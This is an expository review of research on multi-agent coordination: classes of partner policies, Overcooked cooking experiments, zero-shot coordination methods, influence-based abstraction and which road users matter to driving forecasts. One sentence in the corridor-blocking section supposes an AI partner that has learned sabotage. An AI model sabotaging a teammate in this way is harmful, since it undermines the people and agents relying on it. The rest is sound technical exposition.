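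In either room, the agent should match its partner. When it does, the north room is always worth 1, while the south room is worth 2 if the partner chooses A there and 1 if the partner chooses B. To decide which room to aim for, the agent needs to know these values, not just the best action in each room.

The partner has eight pure policies, which form these six classes:

| Partner's first choice | Partner in the north room | Partner in the south room | Agent's best first choice | Payoff |
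|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A or B | A | B | 2 |
| B | A or B | A | A | 2 |
| A | A | B | A or B | 1 |
| A | B | B | A or B | 1 |
| B | A | B | A or B | 1 |
| B | B | B | A or B | 1 |

In the first two classes, the agent should go to the south room, so it doesn't matter what the partner would have done in the north room. This is why the second condition covers only what can happen after a *best* action.

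In the other four classes, the partner's first choice matters even though the agent can start with either A or B, because a plan can be a best response even if it contains a mistake in a room the agent never reaches. Suppose the agent plans to start with A, and its plan matches in the north room but makes a mistake in the south room. This plan is a best response to a partner who starts with A, because the two go north. With a partner who starts with B, the same plan leads south and earns nothing.

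A stricter requirement is that a plan be best in both rooms, whether or not it reaches them. The partner's first choice then stops mattering in the last four classes, so they merge into two. The partner's choice in the north room starts to matter in the first two classes, which split into four. The total remains six by coincidence. The paper's faster algorithm for fully observed games uses this stricter requirement.

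The algorithm stores its results as a graph. Each node contains a state, the partner's next action, the agent's best actions and their value, and links to nodes that describe the partner's later behavior. If agents can't see everything, the node contains a history instead of a state, because what an agent should do depends on what it has seen. A starting node and everything it links to describe one class of complete policies. The graph stays compact because classes share later nodes. In the two-room game, the six classes need two nodes for each room. The algorithm can also merge nodes that have the same history, best actions and value, keeping several links to the next step.

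The theorem's "exactly when" is slightly too strong. Suppose nothing the agent does matters, and its partner does one chore worth 1, either at the first step or at the second. Both kinds of partner leave the agent with the same best responses and the same total payoff, so by definition they share a valued class. After the first step, though, one partner will still earn the team 1 and the other will not, so they fail the second condition. The two conditions can therefore split a class into smaller pieces than necessary. They never group partners who call for different responses, which would be a worse mistake.

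### How far the method scales

Working backwards saves time because the algorithm can take one continuation from each class instead of trying every continuation the partner might have. Lauffer and colleagues compared it with a planner that Szer and Charpillet published in 2006, using both to find every policy that is a best response to something. They tested them on a small kitchen from Overcooked in which each cook has three actions. The older planner hit the 30-minute limit on anything longer than two steps, while the new algorithm could analyse the kitchen's full seven-step task.

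Seven steps is still very short. When agents can't see everything, the algorithm has to go through every sequence of joint actions that could have led to the current step. Two cooks with three actions each have nine joint actions per step, which gives about 4.8 million seven-step sequences. Six actions each over eleven steps would give more than 10¹⁷. The algorithm for fully observed games is faster because it goes through states instead, but Overcooked experiments usually run for 400 steps, far more than anything in the paper. The researchers acknowledge the problem and hope that approximations will help.

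### Kitchens with and without a view of the other cook

The method can at least give exact answers for small kitchens. In the Locked-In kitchen, two cooks share a pot and can only turn left, turn right or use whatever they are facing. They have seven steps to make a soup from a tomato and an onion, and the onion must go in exactly one step after the tomato. When the cooks can see each other, there are two classes. In one, the left cook fetches the onion and the right cook fetches the tomato, and in the other they swap. Each cook holds back at first to see what the other will choose, but at some point they have to commit.

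When the pot blocks the cooks' view, the number of classes rises to six, because a cook has to know in advance who fetches which vegetable and whether the tomato will go in at step 4, 5 or 6. That takes about 2.6 bits instead of 1. Cooks who can see each other don't have to agree on the timing beforehand, since the one with the onion can wait for the tomato.

In two other kitchens, the cooks earn 1 for each onion they put in a pot and can earn at most 2. Schelling Point has one useful tile in the middle, and its two classes differ in who occupies that tile first. Once one cook stands there, the other knows what to do. Cramped Room also has two classes, which differ in who collects the onions first.

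In Coordination Ring, two cooks walk around a central island, can't pass through each other, and have eleven steps to get an onion and a tomato into the same pot. They could disagree about who fetches what, which pot to use and which way to walk, but all of these variations belong to a single class. Each cook can see what the other is doing and adapt in time, so neither needs to know anything about the other's policy in advance.

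Lauffer and colleagues also analysed a signalling game. One agent sees a black or a white square and sends a 0 or a 1. The other sees only the signal and has to name the colour. The receiver has four pure policies. Two use the signal, in opposite ways, and the other two ignore it, one always naming black and the other always naming white. When the receiver ignores the signal, every way of signalling succeeds half the time, so those two policies form one class from the sender's point of view, and the game has three classes in total.

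| Game | Can the partners see each other act? | Classes | What to know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-In | Yes | 2 | Who fetches which vegetable |
| Locked-In, view blocked | No | 6 | Who fetches which, and when |
| Schelling Point | Yes | 2 | Who takes the middle tile first |
| Cramped Room | Yes | 2 | Who collects onions first |
| Coordination Ring | Yes | 1 | Nothing |
| Signalling game | Only the signal | 3 | What the signal means, if anything |

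Seeing a partner replaces prior agreement only if the agent sees the relevant choice while it can still react. If one driver picks a side of the road first and the other sees it in time, the second driver can take the same side, which works with any partner. If they pick at the same moment, seeing each other doesn't help. The two cooks in Schelling Point can see each other, but that doesn't settle who should step onto the tile first. In the signalling game, the receiver sees the signal but never the square, so it can't learn the code by watching within a single round.

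In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) reach much the same conclusion by a different argument. When everyone sees the full state, each agent can work out all the best joint plans from that state and play its part in one of them. The agents fail only if they pick plans that clash immediately. Lauffer and colleagues think such clashes are rare in Overcooked, and that this explains why other researchers could train agents without human data to cook fairly well with people.

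### A partner who blocks the corridor

"Nothing" in the table applies only to certain partners. For Coordination Ring, Schelling Point and Cramped Room, the researchers considered only partners who play their part in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where each cook's policy is a best response to the other's from every state, including states they would reach only by mistake. A cook in Coordination Ring therefore already knows that its partner will respond sensibly to whatever happens.

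Suppose instead that one possible partner will soon walk into the left-hand corridor and stay there for the rest of the game, and another will do the same on the right. The agent should go right with the first partner and left with the second. As in the drivers' game, it must choose before it can tell which partner it has, because the two behave identically until it has set off, and by then there is no time to turn back. Adding these two partners would give Coordination Ring at least two classes, since enlarging the set of partners never merges classes.

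No equilibrium includes a partner who stands in the way, because someone who wants soup has no reason to do so. But a robot with a flat battery, a person looking at their phone, or an AI partner that has learned sabotage could block the other cook. The single class is a sound result, but only about competent partners. An agent working with strangers may need to know, or infer as it goes along, whether its partner is competent.

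### Differences that don't matter can still defeat a trained network

An agent can also fail with a competent partner, even in a game where it needs no prior knowledge. Gessler and colleagues noticed this while playing with trained agents in a public demonstration of Overcooked. In the simplest kitchen, a person could confuse the agents just by leaving plates on several counters. Some agents stood in a corner and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down, although they had the skills to make more soup.

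A simple button game isolates the problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of *N* buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights up for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the pet. The pair gets 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Every button reveals the pet, so Alice can't mislead Bob even if she tries, and guessing "cat" for even bulbs and "dog" for odd ones is a best response to every possible Alice.

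When the researchers trained ten pairs of agents separately, each pair played perfectly together, but the agents failed with partners from other pairs. Each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with the Alices from all ten pairs.

The difference between knowing every best response and knowing enough to act explains what went wrong. Suppose there are ten buttons, and Alice always presses one button for cats and one for dogs. Only two of the 20 bulbs light up, so Bob's guesses for the other 18 don't affect the score. He has 2¹⁸, or 262,144, pure best responses to his own Alice, but only one of them works with every Alice. A strict count gives 100 strategic equivalence classes, one for each pair of buttons. Bob can play well without knowing any of this, but training with a single Alice gives him no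 reason to prefer the policy that works with all of them.

To find out how much of the trouble in Overcooked has the same cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in self-play and measured the gap between self-play and cross-play. They then trained ten more agents, periodically having every pair play together and saving every tenth state. Each agent still trained only with itself, but its training games started from randomly chosen saved states. The agents therefore met situations that strangers create, but they could not develop a shared convention because they never trained together.

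| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Self-play with saved states | Cross-play with saved states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |

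In Forced Coordination, the gap almost disappeared. In the last two kitchens, cross-play scores more than doubled and no pairing failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations, and that the game is therefore a poor test of coordination with strangers. Their conclusion is convincing for Forced Coordination and reasonable for Counter Circuit. But in Coordination Ring the change closed only 40% of the gap, partly because self-play scores also rose as some agents discovered a faster way to cook.

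Nobody has explained the remaining gaps. Counter Circuit is the largest kitchen, so the agents may have missed more of its states. In Coordination Ring, two good ways of working may conflict. The single class that Lauffer and colleagues found there doesn't rule this out, because they studied a different task. Their cooks must get one onion and one tomato into a pot within eleven steps, while those of Gessler and colleagues cook and deliver soups repeatedly. A network may also have failed to learn a policy that works with every sensible partner, even where one exists.

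Later experiments suggest that the training method causes much of the gap. In Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, ordinary self-play had a gap of 246 in Coordination Ring, about twice as large as in the table, with the same basic learning algorithm. The researchers then penalized each training partner for approaching certain states, which forced it to find another way to do its job. The main agent, trained with these partners as well as with copies of itself, scored 333 in self-play and 316 in cross-play, a gap of only 17. In Counter Circuit, it did better in cross-play than any other method they tested, but it still scored 246 in self-play and 168 in cross-play, a gap of 78.

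Kang and colleagues also tested a game in which clashing choices are almost inevitable. Four agents start on the same square in the middle of a grid and have to reach four different goals, which they can divide up in 24 ways. Agents from ordinary self-play scored 990 together but only 77 with strangers, while agents from the new method scored 982 together and 957 with strangers. The agents choose simultaneously, but they can see where everyone is heading and change course if they clash. With enough time to correct mistakes, they seem to need very little prior agreement.

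A simpler remedy is to make the agents behave more randomly while they learn, often by adding a reward for unpredictability called an entropy bonus. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) raised the weight on this bonus to as much as 0.5, when earlier work on Overcooked had used at most 0.1. After training, they removed the randomness by having each agent always take its most likely action. As the weight increased, cross-play scores approached self-play scores in the standard kitchens. This supports the view that those kitchens require little or no prior agreement, though it doesn't show what caused any particular gap between the two scores.

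### New kitchens in which cooks must communicate

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 so that meeting more states in training would not be enough. In their experiments, each cook can see only two squares in any direction and starts in a random place. The recipe changes after each delivery, only one cook can see it, and delivering the wrong dish loses 20 points. There are three types of kitchen, each in a simple and a harder version:

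- In **Grounded Coordination**, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook, for a small penalty.
- In **Test-Time Protocol Formation**, there is no such button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. They could use this to work out a code during the game.
- In **Demo Cook**, the other cook has to infer the recipe from what the informed cook carries and puts in the pot.

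Agents from ordinary self-play scored between about 145 and 195 with their own partners. Many had invented a code, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. The codes failed with strangers, and some agents stood still or kept delivering the wrong soup.

The researchers compared four training methods. Besides ordinary self-play and self-play from saved states, they tried other-play, which randomly swaps the names of the ingredients for each agent during training so that no code can depend on them. They also tried fictitious co-play, which trains one agent with a population of self-play agents, including earlier and less skilled versions of each. These are the average cross-play scores:

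| Kitchen | Self-play | Saved states | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

None of the methods came close to solving these kitchens, and the results vary a lot between pairings. Saved states helped most in Demo Cook Simple, which makes sense because an onion in the pot means onion soup no matter who put it there, just as an even bulb always means a cat. But the meaning of an ingredient on the counter depends on what the cooks have agreed, and meeting more states doesn't create that agreement.

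Forkel and colleagues use a small game from earlier research to show how many points partners can lose without an agreed code. Alice again sees a cat or a dog, but now she has a switch whose "on" and "off" positions have no built-in meaning. She can also show Bob the pet for a penalty of 3, or give up and take 1 point. Bob wins 10 for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and can also give up for 1 point. A pair with an agreed code earns 10. Two strangers with opposite codes get −10, so strangers who rely on codes average 0. If Alice shows Bob the pet, they earn 7 without any agreement, so knowing the code in advance gains them 3 more points.

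Training with a large entropy bonus finds this safe solution when the penalty for showing the pet is 3. When the penalty is 8, Alice gives up, even though showing the pet would still earn 2, which is better than giving up. Bob behaves too randomly during training for her to count on a correct guess after she shows the pet. The randomness that prevents arbitrary codes also prevents the agents from learning solutions that depend on a reliable partner.

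In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) centred each agent's view of the kitchen on the agent itself instead of on a fixed map. Other-play then scored 117 in cross-play on Demo Cook Simple, compared with 47 in the earlier experiments. With the old format, agents had formed conventions about particular places on the map, and swapping the names of the ingredients did nothing to prevent this.

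The researchers then let each agent see which parts of the scene its partner was attending to, and trained the agents to attend to the same objects. The score rose to 132 in cross-play and 143 in self-play. This isn't quite the same task, because the agents receive information that cooks in the original kitchen don't have. The improvement over other-play is also modest, possibly because the cooks' fields of view overlap for only 262 of the 400 steps.

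The effect is clearer in a card game that the same researchers designed, in which two agents have to pick the same card out of five. Agents from ordinary self-play always succeed with their own partners but do no better than chance with strangers. Other-play removes conventions such as "always pick green" without replacing them, so its agents do no better than chance even with their own partners. When agents can see what their partner is attending to during seven rounds before the final choice, strangers pick the same card 82% of the time. They don't need a convention because they can settle on a card while they play.

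But agents do not automatically learn to use what they see. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested models that take the record of play so far as input and are supposed to adapt to a new partner without further training. Two such methods that had worked well for single agents often did worse in OvercookedV2 than agents acting at random. Their scores did not clearly improve with longer play, even though each partner kept the same policy throughout.

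## Which other agents and variables can be left out

An Overcooked kitchen has two cooks, but a driver crossing a city shares the roads with thousands of people. The driver could not sort all their policies into classes, and mostly would not need to, because few of them ever come near. An agent in a large system first needs a way to leave out whole agents, along with the parts of the world that only those agents deal with.

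Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, work out how an agent can leave out other agents and variables without losing any payoff. In their method, influence-based abstraction, the agent keeps a detailed model of its own surroundings and replaces everything else with a prediction of the few variables through which the rest of the world affects it. In one of their examples, a waiter may need to know only how long the food will take, not how the cook prepares it.

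### The influence point

The modeller starts with a list of variables and a diagram showing which ones directly affect others. An agent's local model must include every variable that directly affects the agent's observations or rewards. It can leave out the other variables, the other agents' actions, and everything those agents have seen.

Some things outside an agent's local model still directly affect variables inside it, and Oliehoek and colleagues call them influence sources. In one of their examples, a rover drives towards a target on Mars while a satellite decides whether to plan a route for it. The rover's local model contains its position and whether it has a plan. The only influence source is the satellite's action. The satellite's battery level also affects the rover, but only through that action.

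The other agents follow fixed policies, so the agent can treat the influence sources, *u*, as random and ask how likely each value is. Its own history may contain evidence about this. Let *D* be a part of that history that makes the rest uninformative, so that an agent who knows *D* can't predict the outside causes any better by remembering more. The influence at one step is the conditional probability

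*I*(*u* | *D*) = Pr(*u* | *D*, the other agents' policies, the starting probabilities).

If the source is another agent's action *a*, this probability equals Σ *π*(*a* | *h*) Pr(*h* | *D*), where *h* runs over everything the other agent might have seen and done, and *π* is that agent's policy. An influence point is the full list of these conditional probabilities for every step of the game.

For the rover, *D* is the record of when it had a plan. Since a plan never disappears once it arrives, the rover only needs to know how likely the satellite is to send one at each step, given that it hasn't done so yet.

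### A bus from a distant junction

Suppose a traffic light must decide before each minute whether to give it to a main road or a side road. A car is always waiting on the side road, and letting it through is worth 1. Buses sometimes arrive on the main road from a distant junction, and letting one through is worth 2. A bus that meets a red light takes another route, so no queue builds up. The light should choose the main road whenever the chance of a bus is above one half.

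The distant junction has its own light, queues and pedestrians. Suppose that these affect the local junction only through the buses that reach it. One bus is due every second minute, with the first equally likely to be due in minute one or minute two, but one bus in five never arrives. A camera at the local light records every bus that does, including those that arrive on red.

| Seen so far | Chance of a bus in the next minute | Best choice |
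|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.4 | Side road |
| Bus | 0 | Side road |
| No bus | 0.67 | Main road |
| Bus, then no bus | 0.8 | Main road |
| No bus, then bus | 0 | Side road |
| No bus, then no bus | 0.4 | Side road |

The middle column is the influence point for the first three minutes. The probability that buses run in even minutes and none comes in the first minute is 0.5. The probability that they run in odd minutes and none comes in the first minute is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. After a first minute without a bus, the chance that they run in even minutes is therefore 0.5/0.6, or five sixths, and multiplying by 0.8 gives the 0.67 in the third row.

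The fourth and sixth rows both follow a minute without a bus but require opposite choices, so the light has to remember more than the last minute. It needs no other information about the distant junction. Following the table gives an expected 3.44 over the three minutes, compared with 3 for always choosing the side road.

### Why the prediction is enough

Let *x* be the current value of a local variable, *x*′ its next value and *a* the agent's action. The chance of each next value is

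Σ Pr(*x*′ | *x*, *a*, *u*) *I*(*u* | *D*),

where the sum runs over the values of *u*. The agent can work this out without modelling anything outside, as long as it keeps track of *D*.

Oliehoek and colleagues use this to prove that the local model has the same best-response payoff as the full one. After any history, both models give the same probabilities for what happens next to the local variables. Observations and rewards depend only on those variables, so their probabilities are also the same in both models. At the last step, the value of an action is its expected reward, which is the same in both models. If the values match at one step, they also match at the step before, so they match at every step.

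The local model can be far smaller than the full one. Suppose the rover has 100 possible locations and the satellite has ten battery levels, which it can read exactly. After five steps, the full model has 6.4 billion states, because it includes everything the satellite might have seen and done, while the local model has 700. Computing the influence, however, still requires tracking 32 million combinations of battery level and history.

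A local model is sometimes no smaller than the full one. In another of the paper's examples, two robots search a house for a lost object. The second robot's route is evidence about where the first one is, so *D* includes the entire route, along with everywhere the object has been. In a house with more than 16 rooms, the straightforward local model is already larger than the full one after two steps. It shrinks if the modeller can use further facts, such as that the object doesn't move. Computing an exact influence point is intractable in general, and the method assumes the modeller starts with a correct diagram.

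### How much an inaccurate prediction can cost

An agent could instead learn an approximate influence from simulations. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, prove a limit on what this can cost when the agent can observe all its local variables. If *Î* is the approximate influence, *h* the number of steps and *R* the size of the largest possible reward, the agent loses at most

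2*h*²*R* × max Σ |*I*(*u* | *D*) − *Î*(*u* | *D*)|,

where the maximum is over all steps and all possible values of *D*. The worst single prediction therefore determines the limit, even if the agent will hardly ever need it.

A second version of the bound replaces the sum with √(2*K*), where *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Neural networks that predict probabilities are usually trained to reduce the average of this divergence, which tends to help, although the bound depends on the maximum. The true influence is usually unknown, so a third version compares the predictions with frequencies observed in simulations. This version holds with high probability, but only if there are enough samples for every possible *D*.

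These bounds are very loose. Suppose the traffic light uses a no-show rate of one bus in ten when the true rate is one in five. Its worst prediction is 0.82 instead of 0.67. The first bound then allows a loss of up to 10.9, about three times the total reward the light could expect. The actual loss is zero because every choice in the table stays the same.

The bounds are more useful as a reason to expect that better predictions will lead to better decisions. Congeduti and colleagues also tested this. One of their simulations has four junctions, each with a traffic light. The light at one junction observes only the roads next to it and has to predict whether cars will arrive from the east and north. Cars that leave to the south and west may affect the other lights and then return, so the light needs a record of them. The light's decisions improved as a neural network got better at predicting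 arrivals. The rover's policy was close to optimal after six rounds of training. However, these problems lasted only four to six steps.

### Influences are finer than strategic equivalence classes

If two partners have the same influence on an agent, they leave it with the same local problem. Its best responses and their payoff are then the same, so the partners belong to the same valued class. The reverse doesn't hold. A junction that loses one bus in five and a junction that loses one in ten have different influences, but they belong to the same strategic equivalence class because the light should respond to both the same way.

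The two-by-three game, where only the probability of D matters, is a more extreme case. The influence source is the partner's action, so the influence is the partner's entire mixed policy, including the irrelevant split between C and E. The modeller could remove that split by adding a variable that records only whether the partner chose D, but there would still be infinitely many influences for only three classes.

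According to Oliehoek and colleagues, many models of a partner's mind can lead to the same policy, many policies to the same influence, and many influences to the same best response. Influence-based abstraction stops at influence, so it may keep distinctions that never change what the agent should do.

But stopping early lets the light find its new best choices from the same table if its payoffs change. Suppose the car on the side road becomes more urgent and letting it through is now worth 1.5. The light should then choose the main road only if the chance of a bus is above 0.75, so after a first minute without a bus it should now choose the side road. If it had known only the distant junction's class, it would have had to start again. The two junctions are also no longer equivalent under the new payoffs, because if only one bus in ten goes missing, the light should still choose the main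 road after a first minute without a bus.

### Which road users influence a driver

A driver on a real street doesn't have a correct diagram of what affects what. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to supply part of one for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic scenes. Five labellers watched each 20-second scene and marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in the recording car's position. They were told to include anyone they were unsure about, and a road user counted as an influence if even one labeller marked it.

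Even with such a generous rule, only 13% of road users counted as influential on average. Their average distance was 28 metres, compared with 49 metres for all road users. Cyclists were more likely to count than cars or pedestrians. Almost a quarter of the influential road users had only one vote, so the boundary is unclear. The labels also describe what would affect a human driver, not necessarily what should. For example, a driver might slow down to look at a street performer who has no bearing on the best response.

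The researchers then deleted every road user without a vote and tested six versions of three neural networks that forecast the recording car's path. Each network proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the real path and the closest proposal. If the deleted road users don't matter, a good network's error should stay the same. On average, the error changed by 0.07 to 0.23 metres per scene, or 25% to 38% of the original error.

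That figure makes the effect sound worse than it is, because it counts improvements as well as deteriorations. With one network, MultiPath++, the forecast improved in 43% of scenes. Across the six versions, the mean error rose by only 2% to 8%. But some failures were bizarre. In one scene, deleting supposedly irrelevant road users led the network to predict a right turn in the middle of a straight road.

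Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the networks partly infer where the road is from other vehicles, even though they also receive a detailed map. Nearly empty streets may also have been rare in training, as plates on several counters were for the Overcooked agents. The number of deletions matters too. When the researchers deleted only as many uninfluential road users as there were influential ones, the average change in error fell from 0.13 to 0.05 metres, compared with 0.15 metres when they deleted the influential ones.

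Several remedies helped a little:

- **Randomly deleting stationary road users during training** reduced the average change for one version of MultiPath++ from 0.23 to 0.18 metres, and its forecasts of the original scenes improved too.
- **Deleting road users whom the labellers had not marked** reduced the change from 0.150 to 0.138 metres in a separate experiment, which is barely any improvement relative to the original error.
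- **Using more training data** had a larger effect. The change was 37% of the original error with a tenth of the data and 25% with all of it.

### Influence through other people, and in groups

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, argue that these labels can't support such a test, partly because influence can pass through intermediaries. If an elderly pedestrian makes someone else step aside into your path, the elderly pedestrian has influenced you without coming near you. The labelling instructions deliberately left out such chains, so in a queue of five cars, labellers only had to mark the one directly ahead.

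With influence-based abstraction, the driver could instead replace the cars further ahead in the queue with a prediction of when the nearest car will brake, since they affect the driver only through that car. But this works without loss only if the driver can't see the cars further ahead, because brake lights at the front of the queue give early warning that the nearest car may brake.

The second problem is that the labellers judged road users one at a time, while the test deleted them in groups. Suppose two pedestrians block a car's path. Removing either one changes nothing, so a labeller could reasonably leave both unmarked, but removing both clears the road. Rahimi and colleagues simulated pedestrians who avoid collisions, and found that deleting more than two neighbours who had no influence individually often changed a pedestrian's path. If the same happens in traffic, the recorded path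 is no longer the right answer after a group deletion, and some of the network predictions counted as mistakes may be correct.

Rahimi and colleagues used a simulator to rerun scenes without a particular person, measured each neighbour's true effect, and compared it with what six forecasting networks predicted. The average error was between 0.02 and 0.05 for neighbours with almost no effect, and between 0.33 and 0.72 for those with a substantial one. The networks tended to underestimate influence, especially when it passed through someone else. The researchers conclude that learning to ignore irrelevant people is a smaller problem than estimating the influence of relevant ones.

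The low errors for irrelevant neighbours are weaker evidence than they look, because a network that ignored every neighbour would also get those cases right. The test also removed only one pedestrian at a time, so it doesn't contradict the finding that forecasts change when most of a street's occupants are removed.

Rahimi and colleagues' remedy is to train a network so that its internal description of a scene changes more when a more influential neighbour is removed. The training combines simulated scenes, labelled with each neighbour's measured effect, and unlabelled real recordings. With real pedestrians, the network needed only a quarter of the data to forecast better than an ordinary version. With basketball players, the average error fell only from 0.562 to 0.544 metres. Deleting uninfluential neighbours during training instead raised the error slightly, to 0.569 metres.

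Measuring the effect of every group would be much harder, even in a simulator, because the 17 neighbours in the largest of these simulated scenes can form 131,071 groups. Nobody can replay a real street scene with someone missing. It is therefore unclear how much of the 25% to 38% change comes from networks that pay attention to irrelevant road users, and how much comes from road users who mattered together but not alone.

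## Learning the relevant features of an unfamiliar or adaptable partner

An agent that meets a stranger usually has no list of the stranger's possible policies and no diagram of what affects what, so it has to find the relevant facts while it plays. Neural networks can learn to do this from reward alone, but it is hard to tell exactly what they have learned.

### Cooks that learn how fast their partners are

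Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents in Overcooked with partners that work at different speeds. Each partner can put ingredients in a pot or serve soup, and each job has a fixed wait between actions, for example nine steps for ingredients and one for serving. The agent can't see these waits, but it has an extra action that sets the partner's current job, so it benefits from finding out which job the partner does faster.

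The agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It learned only from rewards for cooking, and nothing in its design singled out the partner. The researchers compared it with three other agents:

- a network without memory, which reacts only to what it currently sees
- a recurrent network that trained with just one partner
- a recurrent network that trained with many partners but couldn't choose their jobs.

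With new partners, the full agent earned more than both the agent without memory and the agent trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they did faster. In another test, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths. A version of the agent trained with such changes switched the new partner to the other job, and soup production recovered.

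To find out what the networks stored, Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of a network's internal values. At the start of an episode, the probes predicted the partner's speeds no better than probes trained on random numbers. They improved as play went on, most for the full agent. They did worst for the agent that couldn't choose its partner's job, worse even than for the agent that had trained with only one partner.

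This fits the idea that relevance depends on the game. A partner's speed at each job matters less to an agent that has no say in which job the partner does. The researchers also noticed that when they made the agent itself faster, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities. But missing evidence may explain part of the result, because the agent without control could not learn its partner's speed at the other job until the partner changed jobs halfway through.

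A successful probe shows that a network's memory contains some information, but not that the network uses it. The agent that trained with one partner never had to tell partners apart, yet the probes could partly read new partners' speeds from its memory. Any record of how quickly soups get made would reveal something about the partner's speed, whether or not the agent acts on it. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, because the memory may hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

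The full agent's choice of jobs is better evidence that it uses information about its partners, since its choices followed their strengths. Choosing this way requires only rough information about which job a partner does faster, which is less than the two speeds the probes looked for. A more direct test would replace the agent's memory with one formed alongside a different partner and see whether its choices change. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose transplanting memories in future work, though mainly to see whether this helps an agent adapt to a partner it has met before.

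They also trained "blind" agents that perceive only their own position, the direction they face and what they are holding. Here the partner only prepares ingredients, and partners differ in how often they act at random. Blind agents trained with a range of partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. An agent can therefore adapt to a partner it never sees, presumably by noticing how the work is going. The researchers take this as a sign of an internal model of the partner, but the number of soups can't show how detailed that model is. These agents couldn't assign jobs, so a partner's ability can be relevant even to an agent that has no control over it, because a cook with an erratic partner has to do more of the work itself.

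### Grouping partners by how well they play together

The partners in these kitchens never tried to adapt to the agent. When both sides can adapt, they may settle on a poor convention because one of them happened to start with it. *ConventionPlay* trains agents to look for a better one.

It defines a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that, once they know it, is enough for them to coordinate. This resembles the idea behind strategic equivalence classes, except that a policy can belong to several conventions, just as a bilingual person can hold a conversation in English or French.

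To find the conventions in a task, the method trains a population of policies separately in self-play, then has every pair play together. A table *X* records the average return *X*ᵢⱼ when policy *i* plays with policy *j*. There are two ways to group the policies from this table.

Spectral clustering groups policies whose rows are similar. After rescaling the returns, it measures the similarity of two rows *x* and *y* as exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²), which is 1 for identical rows and decreases as the distance between rows grows.

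Matrix factorisation looks for a small set of conventions that can reproduce the table:

*X*ᵢⱼ ≈ Σ *Z*ᵢₛ *W*ₛ *Z*ⱼₛ,

where the sum runs over conventions *s*, *Z*ᵢₛ measures how strongly policy *i* belongs to convention *s*, and *W*ₛ is the return when two followers of *s* meet. Each policy then joins the convention to which it belongs most strongly. This assumes that any two followers of a convention work well together, which is false when partners need different roles, as they do at the one-lane bridge. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also told both methods how many conventions to look for, much as L-BRDiv's designers did with the number of policies.

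Grouping is useful even for ordinary training, because self-play finds some conventions far more often than others. In one test, four conventions were equally good, but one included six of the ten possible actions and two included only one action each. Most policies in the population followed the six-action convention. When the researchers instead trained an agent with partners drawn equally from each group, it earned up to 40% more with test partners equally likely to follow any of the four conventions.

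### Probing a partner who might adapt

*ConventionPlay* trains agents at three levels:

- **Level 0** agents follow one fixed convention.
- **Level 1** agents have trained with partners from at least two conventions but not all of them, so they can adapt within limits.
- **The level 2** agent trains with partners from both lower levels. It can't tell at first whether a partner is able to switch, so it has to find out.

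The researchers tested this in three tasks. In the first, two agents try to choose the same action out of eight in each of 20 rounds. In the second, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, they take turns applying tools to an object that they can make in five ways. The table shows the results when every convention has a different value. Scores are percentages of the highest return in the task, which many partners can't reach. The comparison method is fictitious co-play, which was also used in the OvercookedV2 kitchens.

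| Task | Fixed partners: fictitious co-play | Fixed partners: *ConventionPlay* | Adaptable partners: fictitious co-play | Adaptable partners: *ConventionPlay* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 37 | 37 | 24 | 53 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56 | 61 | 54 | 66 |
| Task-Relay | 39 | 45 | 14 | 54 |

Across all the tests in which conventions differ in value, the researchers report gains of 10% to 50% with adaptable partners and losses of 0% to 5% with fixed ones. The losses were occasionally larger. In a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions were better than others, the new agent scored 74 with fixed partners, and the best alternative scored 81.

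The losses come from probing. When a fixed partner insisted on the least valuable action in the matching game, most of the other agents gave in after one to three rounds. The *ConventionPlay* agent tried other actions for three to six rounds before giving in. In Task-Relay, probing also helped break a deadlock in which each agent waits for the other to commit.
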